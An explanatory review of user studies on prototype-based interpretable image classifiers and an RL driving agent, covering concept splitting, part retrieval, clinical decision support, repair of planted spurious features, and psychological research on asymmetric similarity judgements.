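Sometimes people can't say what a prototype depicts because it depicts two things. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in PIP-Net, a 2023 part-prototype network whose prototypes can count towards several classes. PIP-Net explains each prototype with the ten training patches that activate it most strongly. For some prototypes, these patches show different parts, such as the heads of some birds and the wings of others.

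Their method, YoursProtoP, lets a user split such a prototype. The user sorts the patches into two groups, and the program copies the prototype. It then trains the original to respond to one group and the copy to the other, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Finally, it adjusts the weights that connect the two prototypes to the classes.

Fifty-four people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, tried this out, 18 each on CUB, Stanford Cars and Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. Each participant saw ten prototypes and decided whether each was consistent. If they called one inconsistent, they labelled every patch as "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something else", working out for themselves what A and B were. The program split the prototype while they continued. At the end, they compared the patches of each new prototype with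 those of the original and said which set was more consistent.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes called inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| New prototypes judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between users on the labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Agreement between users and the program | 92% | 78% | 54% |
| Average time (minutes) | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |

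The first row doesn't show how common mixed prototypes are in PIP-Net. A program had searched each model for prototypes whose patches fell into separate groups in the network's feature space, and participants saw only the ten with the clearest separation. The study included no prototypes that the program classed as consistent, so we don't know whether participants would have called many of those inconsistent too. The instructions may have encouraged that answer. Participants were asked "Can you split these images into at least two distinct groups of concepts?" and told that a prototype they could split was not consistent, but with a little effort people can split almost any ten photographs into two groups.

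The agreement between users is better evidence. Nobody told them what A and B should be, so if they sorted the patches the same way, they probably saw the same two things. If two people sorted ten patches into A and B at random, and we matched their labels in whichever way gave the higher agreement, they would agree on about 62% of the patches on average. If they also used "Something else" for a third of the patches, this would fall to about 42%. The 89% for birds and 87% for cars are well above both figures, so people saw much the same concepts in these prototypes. The 50% for pets is about what random sorting would produce.

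Michalski and colleagues suspect that the pet prototypes mix more than two concepts, so that each user would have to choose which two to separate. For example, a prototype that covers ears, noses and paws can be split in three sensible ways. They suggest splitting such prototypes in several rounds, but did not test this.

Users judged most of the new prototypes more consistent than the originals, but they knew which were which. The screen always showed the original patches above the new ones, with a note that the lower group "was generated based on your classification". Users may have favoured the new prototypes because they had helped to make them. The result for pets makes this a real concern, because users disagreed about how to sort the patches and still preferred 80.4% of the new prototypes. Each user may have got a split that suited them, which is the purpose of a personalised method,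 or users may have approved of almost any split. Researchers could test this by hiding which set is new and including some splits made by other users or at random.

For the birds, some evidence doesn't depend on users' opinions. Michalski and colleagues also let the program split the ten prototypes on its own. Purity, a computed measure of how often a prototype's patches show the same annotated body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But more splits may reduce accuracy, as they did on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds.

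### Naming the class from its prototypes

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) based a test on the party game "Guess who?", in which players identify a person from a few features. Fifteen people looked at the prototypes for a class and picked its name from a list of ten, so each answer could be marked right or wrong. The classes came from ImageNet and included airliners, grand pianos, mosques, snowmobiles and toasters.

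The researchers chose everyday classes because identifying bird species requires expert knowledge. A layperson may see that a prototype shows a long white neck and still not know that it belongs to a western grebe. A wrong answer would reflect the person's knowledge of birds more than the quality of the prototype. Almost everyone knows what a toaster looks like, so if people can't recognise one from its prototypes, the problem is probably the prototypes.

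Participants named the right class in 98% of cases with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, compared with 10% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, participants knew the class and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each prototype was useful for identifying it. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's were fully useful.

The 98% and the 27% are compatible because ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, and one clear picture can be enough to identify the class. If each prototype had an independent one-in-three chance of revealing the class, at least one of the ten would do so 98% of the time. Some prototypes also show the whole object, including two of the ten for snowmobiles. The other classes on the list look nothing like a snowmobile, so one of those two pictures is enough.

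"Fully useful" is also a strict standard, because every answer about a prototype had to be "Yes". If all 15 people judged a prototype and each had a 92% chance of finding it useful, they would all answer "Yes" only about 29% of the time. The 27% therefore doesn't mean that people considered the other 73% useless. The average share of "Yes" answers would have been easier to interpret.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also asked participants whether each prototype repeated what others showed. They had seen many near-duplicates among ProtoPNet's bird prototypes. For example, five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe show its neck. But participants often answered "No" when a prototype seemed irrelevant, so a "No" could mean either that the prototype was distinctive or that it was meaningless, an ambiguity the researchers acknowledge.

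ProtoTree's 55% is hard to compare with ProtoPNet's 98%, because the game assumes that each prototype belongs to a class. This is true of ProtoPNet, but ProtoTree's prototypes belong to forks in a tree, and those near the top separate large groups of classes. On the path to "snowmobile", the prototypes suggest an aeroplane until the last one, which shows snow. A participant could recognise what every prototype shows and still answer "airliner". The low score shows that people can't easily guess the class from the path, but it doesn't show that the individual prototypes are unclear.

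A correct answer doesn't prove that someone understood the prototype either. One of ProtoPNet's snowmobile prototypes shows skis, but Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that in new photographs it also matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. Someone who sees the skis and says "snowmobile" guesses correctly but misunderstands what the prototype matches. Similarly, a rusty blackbird prototype shows the neck, but its closest matches in new photographs were at the eyes, the beak and the neck. To catch these misunderstandings, researchers have to show people a new image and ask where the prototype will match.

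### Finding the part again

*DisParQ*, published in October 2026, reports a study of this question that compared DisParQ with two other methods, PIP-Net and CFM. DisParQ divides an image into regions and assigns each location to exactly one of 1,024 learned prototypes, using at most 16 per image. It learns the prototypes without class labels or text. CFM's prototypes come from a network trained on images together with text, and they may overlap in an image.

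The researchers recruited 120 native English speakers through Clickworker. Each answered 42 questions, with seven about consistency and seven about finding the part for each of the three methods. The images came from CUB, Stanford Cars and PartImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs with the parts of each object marked. The researchers chose prototypes by drawing random test images and taking one of the four prototypes that mattered most for each prediction. Unlike in the splitting study, where a program passed prototypes on to users, this selection didn't favour unusually bad prototypes. All three methods used the same display, which showed the patches that activated the prototype most strongly.

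For the consistency questions, participants rated "how clearly do all images show the same visual feature" from 1 ("not consistent at all") to 5 ("fully consistent"). Overall, they rated DisParQ's prototypes significantly higher than those of PIP-Net and CFM (p < 0.001 for both). The difference was largest on birds. On cars, DisParQ's ratings were significantly higher than CFM's but not PIP-Net's, and on PartImageNet all three methods received similarly low ratings.

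In the part-retrieval task, participants looked for the prototype in a new image. They chose one of four lettered regions or "None of the above". The model had identified all four regions, and the right answer was the region where it located the prototype.

| Method | Overall | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.05% | 65.00% | 72.86% | 69.29% |
| PIP-Net | 60.12% | 63.57% | 63.57% | 53.21% |
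| CFM | 51.50% | 50.00% | 56.67% | 48.57% |

Someone who always picked a region at random would score 25% on average, and participants scored significantly higher than that with every method. They did significantly better with DisParQ than with the other methods, both overall and on every dataset, except when compared with PIP-Net on birds. The paper's main text gives CFM's overall result as 53%, but the appendix gives 51.50%, which fits the other figures if the 40 answers to one of CFM's car questions are missing.

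"None of the above" was never the right answer, but it let participants who saw no resemblance say so instead of guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time. If a prototype meant nothing to anyone and everyone answered honestly, it would therefore score close to 0% rather than 25%.

#### Why this tests more than a rating

People rate a prototype's consistency only from the patches that activate it most strongly, which show it at its best. If all of these patches show a bird's head, people can reasonably give the prototype a 5, even if the model is responding to a dark background that the photographs happen to share.

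In the retrieval task, participants apply their idea of the prototype to an image they haven't seen, and the model's output shows whether they were right. Someone who thinks the prototype stands for heads will pick the region on the head, which is wrong if the model finds the prototype in the background. People who use the rating scale more generously than others have no advantage.

The ratings and the part-finding task also gave different results. On PartImageNet, people rated the three methods about equally, but they found the right region 16 percentage points more often with DisParQ than with PIP-Net. On birds, they rated DisParQ's prototypes significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's, but found the part almost equally well with both. Ratings alone would have missed DisParQ's advantage on PartImageNet and suggested an advantage on birds that hardly helped people find the part.

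The low ratings on PartImageNet may be due to the variety of its objects. If a prototype's patches show the heads of a snake, a lizard and a leopard, they share neither colour nor shape, so a participant may call them inconsistent but still be able to find the head in a photograph of a turtle. Participants weren't asked what they thought a prototype depicted, which would have helped to test this explanation.

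#### What can make the part easy or hard to find

The other three regions also affect the score, much as the second explanation did in the choices between two classes. Because DisParQ assigns each location to a single prototype, its four regions can't overlap, and a participant may only have to tell a head from a tail. CFM allows several prototypes to cover the same location. If two of its lettered regions include the head, even someone who knows the prototype stands for heads may pick the wrong one. Overlap is a drawback for people reading an explanation, but a different problem from an unclear prototype. A fairer comparison of the prototypes alone would use regions equally far apart for all methods.

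The results also rest on few prototypes. Each of the three versions of the survey had seven questions per method, which gives about seven retrieval questions per method and dataset, each answered by 40 people. The significance tests account for differences between people but not for the choice of prototypes. If, for illustration, accuracy varied between prototypes with a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two methods on one dataset would have a standard error of about 13 points. The 16-point gap on PartImageNet could then be due in large part to which prototypes the researchers drew. Over all three datasets, the standard error would be about 8 points, so DisParQ's 17.5-point lead over CFM would still be fairly convincing, but its 9-point lead over PIP-Net would not.

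*DisParQ* describes the retrieval task as a measure of how well people can predict the model's reasoning, but the task tests only whether they can predict where the model finds a prototype. People did not have to say how much the prototype counted towards the decision or which class the model chose. Even with the best method, they chose the wrong region about three times in ten, with only four to choose from.

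## Prototypes used for a task: medicine, model repair and a driving agent

In the studies described so far, people answered questions about explanations. In practice, they would use explanations for tasks such as diagnosing a patient, repairing a model or deciding when to stop relying on one. Researchers have tested prototypes in all three situations. The medical results are harder to interpret because the model's prediction is often useful by itself, and the explanation has to help beyond that.

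### Reading EEGs with a prediction and a prototype

Intensive care units use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, to detect seizures and related patterns that can harm patients. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that sorts recordings into six classes: seizures, four other abnormal patterns and "other". Its 45 prototypes are whole recordings rather than parts of recordings. Thirty each belong to a single class, and the other 15 each lie between two classes because many real recordings do.

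Eight medical professionals classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. With help, they also saw the model's probability for each class and one comparable prototype. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and every participant did better with help, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

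Practice doesn't explain this improvement. Five of the eight worked unaided first, and they scored 27 points higher on average with help. The other three had help first, and they scored 20 points higher with it than without it. Practice would increase the first difference and reduce the second, so if its effect was the same in both groups, the help raised scores by about 23 or 24 points.

The study shows that the system as a whole helped, but it doesn't show whether the prototypes contributed. A participant could have ignored the prototype and picked the class with the highest probability. The comments suggest some people relied on the probabilities. One participant found it "useful to have the probabilities", while another thought the model struggled most with finding comparable recordings. Measuring what the prototypes contributed would require a third session in which participants see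 the probabilities without the prototypes.

The choice of recordings may also have favoured the probabilities. Barnett and colleagues selected recordings on which their expert annotators largely agreed, which makes the right answers more reliable. Across the full dataset, two annotators agreed only 52% of the time. The study therefore left out ambiguous recordings, where a clinician has most reason to question a prediction and a prototype for comparison might be most useful.

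### Separating the explanation from the advice

In a medical study, the model's prediction is advice, and the prototypes explain it. Two later studies included a condition in which clinicians saw the prediction without an explanation.

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to judge whether lung nodules were malignant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics to estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the foetal head.

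| Study | No help | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | 47% correct | not tested | 71% correct |
| Nicolson and colleagues | average error of 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Gallée and colleagues | not tested | baseline | better when the model was right, worse when it was wrong |

Only Nicolson and colleagues tested all three conditions. Their participants estimated the age in 65 images without help, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and its explanation, waiting at least a day between conditions.

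The model was an adapted ProtoPNet. Because ProtoPNet is a classifier and age is continuous, the researchers divided the range from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 intervals, most of them about two weeks long. After they removed the smaller weights, an explanation showing four of the 65 prototypes covered 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%.

The prediction alone reduced the average error by 7.8 days, and the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, so about 85% of the total improvement came from the prediction. If the study had included only the first and last conditions, the whole 9.2 days would have looked like the benefit of an explainable model.

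The additional 1.4 days could easily be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues report p = 0.6, but their test treats the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. They also list how much each participant's error changed, which allows a more suitable paired test. That test gives p = 0.35 and a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. So the study doesn't show that the explanations helped, but it can't rule out a benefit about half as large as the advice's.

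Everyone also saw the explanations last, so any benefit from them can't be separated from the effect of practice. Researchers could avoid this by giving half the participants the prediction alone again in the third stage.

#### How far clinicians followed the model

Nicolson and colleagues had expected explanations to increase trust, trust to increase reliance on the model, and reliance to improve the estimates. They measured reliance partly by the weight of advice:

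weight of advice = (first estimate − later estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220, and she then changes her estimate to 213. She has moved 13 of the 20 days towards the model's estimate, so the weight is 0.65. The average weight in the study was also 0.65 when clinicians saw only the prediction, and 0.71 when they also saw the explanation. The difference was not significant.

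Trust did not rise either. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although neither change was significant. Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, but this may be because they were doing the task for the third time.

Participants varied widely around these averages. With the explanation, errors fell for six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. Some of this spread is due to chance, since each person's average is based on 65 images. Chance alone would give these changes a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 days, assuming that errors on single images vary about as much as the study reports for the model and for unaided clinicians, and that they are unrelated between stages. The actual standard deviation is 4.3 days,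 so participants probably did respond differently to the explanation, but less so than the individual results suggest.

Two participants show how an explanation can change the size of people's errors without improving their judgement of the evidence. The first agreed with the model on 49% of the images when shown only its prediction and on 98% with the explanation, and their error fell by 7.1 days. The second participant's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions.

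The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so a participant who copied every estimate would have beaten the group's average in all three stages. When a model is this much better than its users, even a poor explanation will improve their results if it persuades them to copy the model. To test whether explanations help people judge the advice, Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often participants moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and did not when it was further away. This share rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was again not a significant difference.

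The task may have encouraged copying. Sonographers normally determine gestational age by taking measurements, such as head circumference, and comparing them with a growth chart. They have no training in estimating it by eye, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that nobody is an expert at this.

Several participants also found the explanations hard to follow. One couldn't see why the explanations referred to completely different stages of pregnancy. The model's design may be responsible, because the researchers had dropped ProtoPNet's rule that each prototype belongs to one class, assuming that a feature of the foetal head could be relevant to several neighbouring age intervals. Sharing prototypes between intervals makes sense for the calculation, but it weakens the simple argument that a foetus is 30 weeks old because it looks like another 30-week foetus.

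### When the model is wrong

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that explanations might work more consistently if they matched the way clinicians reason, for example by referring to diagnostic guidelines. The radiologists in the 2024 study saw roughly this kind of explanation.

The Proto-Caps model rates a lung nodule on features that radiologists use, such as how round it is, how sharp its margin is and whether it has spikes. For each feature, it finds a prototype, a nodule from the training data that is typical of that feature, and it predicts malignancy from the closest prototypes. A radiologist therefore knows which property each prototype is supposed to show, unlike someone viewing ProtoPNet's bird patches.

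Gallée and colleagues showed each radiologist 36 nodules. For 12 of them, the radiologist saw only the predicted malignancy, from 1 ("benign") to 5 ("malignant"). For another 12 they also saw the scores for each feature, and for the other 12 they saw the prototypes as well. The model was wrong about half of the nodules in each set, although it is normally right 93% of the time. The radiologists then rated each nodule themselves, and a rating counted as correct if it was within one point of the right answer.

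When the model was right, the radiologists did best with both scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, they did worse with both than with the prediction alone, while adding only the scores made little difference. They were fairly confident in correct predictions with any of the displays, but their confidence in incorrect predictions tended to rise as they were shown more explanation.

*Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023), which introduced Proto-Caps, suggests instead that prototypes can help users assess a prediction by raising suspicion when they look very different from the nodule. It gives an example with such mismatches for two features. The later study gives no sign that radiologists used the prototypes to catch errors in this way.

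The evidence for harm is still weak. Each combination of display and correctness has only 36 answers, from six radiologists judging six nodules. Gallée and colleagues don't describe rotating the nodules between displays, so the mistakes shown with prototypes may have been more convincing. The radiologists also worked from single two-dimensional slices, without the patient's history or the adjustable three-dimensional images they normally use. Gallée and colleagues suspect this made the radiologists less confident and easier to influence.

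In a hospital, an explanation's effect on radiologists' overall accuracy would depend on how often the model is right. If the model is right 93% of the time, correct predictions outnumber incorrect ones by about 13 to 1, so a gain of one percentage point in radiologists' accuracy on the correct predictions would offset a loss of about 13 points on the incorrect ones. Even if overall accuracy improved, the explanation could be unacceptable if it made radiologists accept more of the model's missed cancers, since missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan.

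The two studies suggest that explanations in familiar terms make clinicians more likely to follow advice, even when it is wrong. Sonographers confused by heatmaps and image patches sometimes ignored good advice, and radiologists who saw an argument in their own terms seem to have been more easily persuaded by bad advice. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, but it would be worth testing by giving the same clinicians the same predictions with both kinds of explanation.

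The problem isn't specific to prototypes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI system's ability. Three of these 11 also found over-reliance or related biases, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

#### What the radiologists found helpful

After the test cases, five of the six radiologists said that the feature scores had helped them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Three agreed that the scores had made their work easier, and four agreed that the prototypes had. These differences mean little with only six participants.

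The radiologists used the explanations as a second opinion and as a reminder of the criteria for malignancy. They said that the numbers supported their intuition, while the prototypes helped them follow the model's reasoning. One wrote that the examples could draw attention back to parts of the nodule missed at first glance. Four wanted more information, such as the nodule's size or the patient's history. Even if these accounts are accurate, the explanations may still have made the radiologists too trusting when the model was wrong.

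Sonographers who found the explanations helpful tended to reduce their error more between the second and third stages (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error). Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age and clinical experience, predicted who would benefit.

Physicians can also evaluate the matches themselves. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) presents another prototype model for EEGs. In its study, five physicians ranked candidate recordings by their similarity to each of 100 others. All but one were board-certified, with 2 to 16 years of clinical practice, so they could judge similarity on medical grounds. But the task involved no diagnosis, so the results don't show whether such matches improve diagnosis.

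### Finding planted faults

A prototype can also show that a model has learned the wrong thing. If all the training photographs of one bird species contain the same irrelevant object, the model may learn to recognise the object instead of the bird, and one of its prototypes may show that object. A user who notices this could remove the prototype.

In most studies, nobody knows for certain which prototypes are faulty, so researchers rely on opinion. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoided this by introducing the faults themselves. They added a coloured square at a random position in every CUB training photograph of the first 100 species, with a different colour for each species, and left the other 100 species unchanged. They trained a ProtoPNet on these photographs and selected a version that had clearly learned to use the squares.

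A prototype that shows only an orange square is wrong because the researchers know that the square has nothing to do with the bird. The task therefore has correct answers that don't depend on taste, unlike the question of whether a patch "makes sense". Donnelly and colleagues marked 27 of the model's 1,509 prototypes as clearly faulty. For each of these, the prototype's rectangle and the three training patches most similar to it all lay entirely on a square.

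#### Removing a prototype without retraining the network

Deleting a prototype changes the totals for its species, so the remaining weights may no longer work well together. The usual solution is to retrain the model, which takes time and may bring the fault back. Donnelly and colleagues developed Proto-RSet to avoid retraining. It prepares a Rashomon set, a large collection of ProtoPNets that fit the training data almost equally well, and the user's choices narrow it down.

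The models in the collection share the same prototypes and differ only in the weights of the last step. Near the best weights, w*, the method approximates the training loss, a measure of the model's error, by a bowl-shaped function:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each prototype, and H is a matrix that describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The lists of weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit, 20% above the minimum in this study, form an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means keeping only the part of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is no such part, the tool tells the user that the loss can't stay below the limit without that prototype. The calculation takes seconds because the rest of the network stays the same.

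#### What the participants removed

Donnelly and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and asked them to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured square. Of the 51 people who finished, they rejected the 20 who had either found fewer than three of the 27 marked prototypes or removed more than two from photographs without a square. The results cover only the other 31, so they show what people who meet this standard can do with the tool.

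The 31 participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each, but only 27 were on the list, so at least 66% of the removed prototypes were not on it. Some of these probably did depend on a square, because the list was deliberately strict and left out prototypes whose rectangle included both a square and part of the bird. Others may have been harmless, and the rejection rule would not have caught their removal because it counted only prototypes from photographs without squares. Donnelly and colleagues don't report how many of the 27 the participants found on average. Four participants earned the bonus for correcting all the errors within 30 minutes.

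Participants took 33.6 minutes on average, including 2.1 minutes of computing time. If they looked at all 1,509 prototypes, they spent little more than a second on each. This is possible because a bright square is easy to spot and they knew what to look for. In practice, a user would first have to suspect that something like a ruler in a medical photograph or a photographer's watermark was influencing the model.

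Donnelly and colleagues compared their method with ProtoPDebug, an earlier tool that retrains the network to avoid the prototypes a user rejects. No participant used ProtoPDebug. The researchers ran it, and two simpler methods, on the lists of prototypes that participants had removed with Proto-RSet:

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
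| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Deleting the prototypes, then retraining the last step | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Deleting the prototypes only | almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |

The ± values are standard deviations. Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and much more predictable, since ProtoPDebug sometimes produced a far less accurate model. Compared with retraining only the last step, Proto-RSet was about four times as fast and barely more accurate. But retraining the last step can give removed prototypes some of their weight back, which Proto-RSet rules out.

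For one participant who had found all 27 faults, the researchers also counted the faulty prototypes left in the repaired models, this time including any whose rectangle lay mostly on a square. ProtoPDebug left 21 (6.3% of its model's prototypes) and Proto-RSet left seven (0.5%). The percentages make the difference look larger than it is because ProtoPDebug's model had far fewer prototypes in total.

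None of the methods improved accuracy much on average, even though they removed faults. The photographs used to measure accuracy had no squares, so the faulty prototypes had little to detect. A repair should help when a photograph shows a square beside the wrong bird, such as an auklet's orange square next to a sparrow. Such photographs would have tested directly whether the participants had repaired the model's behaviour.

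Donnelly and colleagues also used Proto-RSet themselves on a ProtoPNet for classifying skin lesions, in which nobody had planted a fault. They judged ten of its 21 prototypes to be redundant or focused on something other than the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet flagged the tenth as necessary, and accuracy dropped to 57.9% when they removed it anyway.

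This prototype had looked just as irrelevant as the others. It may have captured something useful that wasn't clear from the picture, or the model may have depended on a real fault in the data. The drop in accuracy is consistent with both explanations. There was no such doubt about the planted squares.

### Anticipating when a driving agent will fail

Prototypes can also explain the actions of a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which makes a trained agent choose its actions by comparing the current situation with prototypes. In a racing game, one prototype might show a typical situation for turning left. PW-Net uses the same kind of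 similarity formula as ProtoPNet and combines the scores into a value for each action.

A user study by Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net led to better task performance and better-calibrated trust than standard explanations or no explanation. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on the agent where it does well and not where it fails. But PW-Net's prototypes were chosen by hand, which is impractical when a situation is a long list of numbers instead of a picture.

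*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* replaces this manual step with a method that groups the agent's situations by their main action and takes one real situation as the prototype for each group. When the racing agent used comparisons with these prototypes, it earned about as much reward as the original agent.

The user study had two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes, while the other was told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that "no explanation is available". Both groups looked at 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, where the agent drove safely. The other ten came from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles, where it failed.

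The groups gave similar ratings in the familiar scenes. In the unfamiliar ones, people who had seen the prototypes were more likely to expect trouble, while the group without an explanation tended to overestimate the car's safety. General caution would have lowered the ratings for the familiar scenes too, so the prototypes did not simply make people more cautious. They also did not raise overall confidence, which is reasonable when half of the scenes end in failure.

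This seems a better outcome than in the radiology study, where explanations increased confidence in wrong predictions. But the radiologists saw prototypes that the model had selected for each nodule as evidence for its prediction. Participants in the driving study saw the same few prototypes for every scene. These described how the agent drives in general and were not presented as evidence that it would handle a particular scene well.

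The design also allowed people to predict failures without understanding the agent. Every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one ended in failure, so anyone who rated strange-looking roads as unsafe would have been right each time. The prototypes may have helped only by showing what the game normally looks like, which makes a red obstacle stand out. To test this, researchers could show another group ordinary scenes without saying which action each one stands for. They could also include unfamiliar scenes that the agent handles well and familiar ones where it fails, so participants would have to judge how the agent would respond.

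Participants also rated how well the automatically selected prototypes and the earlier, hand-picked ones represented each action. The two sets scored about equally well for accelerating, and participants slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions. Automating the choice therefore appears to make the prototypes only slightly less representative in a game whose scenes people can see. Researchers have yet to test whether people can understand the prototypes in settings without pictures, where the automatic method is needed most.

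Later work has moved from games to real cars. Kenny (2024) describes CW-Net, which uses concepts that people understand, rather than prototypes, to explain a self-driving car's planned behaviour. In tests on a real car, these explanations helped the human driver predict what it would do. MIT News reports similar results from larger online studies based on real traffic situations in Las Vegas. It also describes a case in which the explanations revealed that the car had not been properly set up to detect a cyclist and had stopped only because of its emergency braking. A safety driver who knows this can slow down or take over earlier the next time.

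## Why judgements of what looks like what are unstable

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that when people judge whether two pictures look alike, their answer depends on how the question is worded and what else they are looking at, as well as on the pictures. In many of the studies described so far, researchers ask people for this judgement, then tend to treat it as a fact about the pictures and check whether the model's similarity score agrees with it.

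### Swapping the two pictures

ProtoPNet computes similarity as closeness between points in a space, and psychologists long described human similarity judgements the same way. Distance is the same in both directions, so a region of the query image should be as similar to a prototype as the prototype is to the region. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, disputed that human judgements are symmetric in this way. In his study, 66 of 69 students preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse.

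He proposed that people compare features instead:

S(a, b) = θ · f(features of both) − α · f(features of a only) − β · f(features of b only)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that depend on the task. Someone who is asked how similar a is to b concentrates on a, so the features unique to a count for more than those unique to b, and α is larger than β.

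Suppose a prototype and the region it matched share five features, such as a grey crown and a short beak. The prototype has four features that the region lacks, and the region has one that the prototype lacks. Each feature counts as 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

- How similar is the region to the prototype? 5 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.4
- How similar is the prototype to the region? 5 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.6

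Both scores are for the same two pictures, but the second is less than half the first. If people are asked how similar the pictures are to each other, α and β should be equal. With both at 0.5, the score is 2.5 in either order.

Tversky also tested this with pictures. Two groups of 67 students rated how similar the left figure was to the right figure in 16 pairs of geometric figures, with the positions reversed for the second group. Ratings were significantly higher when the simpler or less regular figure was on the left, but he doesn't report the size of the difference. In a related experiment, 32 people saw two letters for about a millisecond each and said whether they were the same. They mistook a letter for one that contained it, such as F for E, in 17.1% of cases, and for one that it contained, such as E for F, in 12.4%.

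The order may therefore also matter in studies of prototypes. Participants in the ProDG study rated how similar the prototype was to the query image, so the prototype was in the position of a. If prototypes tend to be clearer and richer than the regions they match, asking how similar the query image was to the prototype would have produced higher ratings. No study described here has used both orders.

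The formula can't predict a rating until someone decides what counts as a feature. *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can list them in advance and independently of the context. This is a serious problem for bird photographs, where one person might see "brown" and another "brown with a buff edge". The asymmetry doesn't depend on having the right list, because it also shows up in the ratings.

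### What else is on the screen

Tversky also showed students a drawing of a face with a neutral expression and asked which of three other faces was most similar to it. One of the three always frowned and another always smiled. When the third face also smiled, 44% chose the face that always frowned and 42% the one that always smiled. When the third face frowned, 12% chose the face that always frowned and 80% the one that always smiled. Tversky's explanation is that two smiling faces make the smile stand out, so people group those two together and the neutral face with the frowning one.

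A simpler explanation, that two similar options split the votes, accounts for only some of the effect. Even if everyone who chose the third face would otherwise have chosen the one it resembles, the frowning face would have received 44% in the first group and 20% in the second. The same correction shrinks the effect much more in his example with countries. Sweden's share as the country most similar to Austria fell from 49% to 14% when Norway replaced Poland, but Sweden and Norway together still had 40%.

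This may have affected the side-by-side choices in the pairwise study of 2023. If one match was obviously similar in colour, workers may have judged the other by colour too, even if it was based on shape. A method's result would then depend partly on which properties workers noticed in the competing methods' matches.

Even when people see pairs one at a time, their rating of one pair can depend on the other pairs in the study. Students rated neighbouring countries as more similar when their list covered both Europe and America than when it covered only one continent (p < 0.05). People easily overlook features that every item shares until they see an item without them. A study that mixes birds with cars may therefore get higher ratings for the same pairs of birds than a study that shows only birds, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

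### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that saying two things are similar means nothing until someone adds in what respect. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) gives the example of Mary, who says that John is similar to Bill. Her listener may not know what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players.

Medin and colleagues take the criticism seriously but don't accept that similarity is arbitrary. They point out that people agree fairly well when they rate it. In their view, people work out in what respect two items are similar while comparing them, and each item affects how people see the other.

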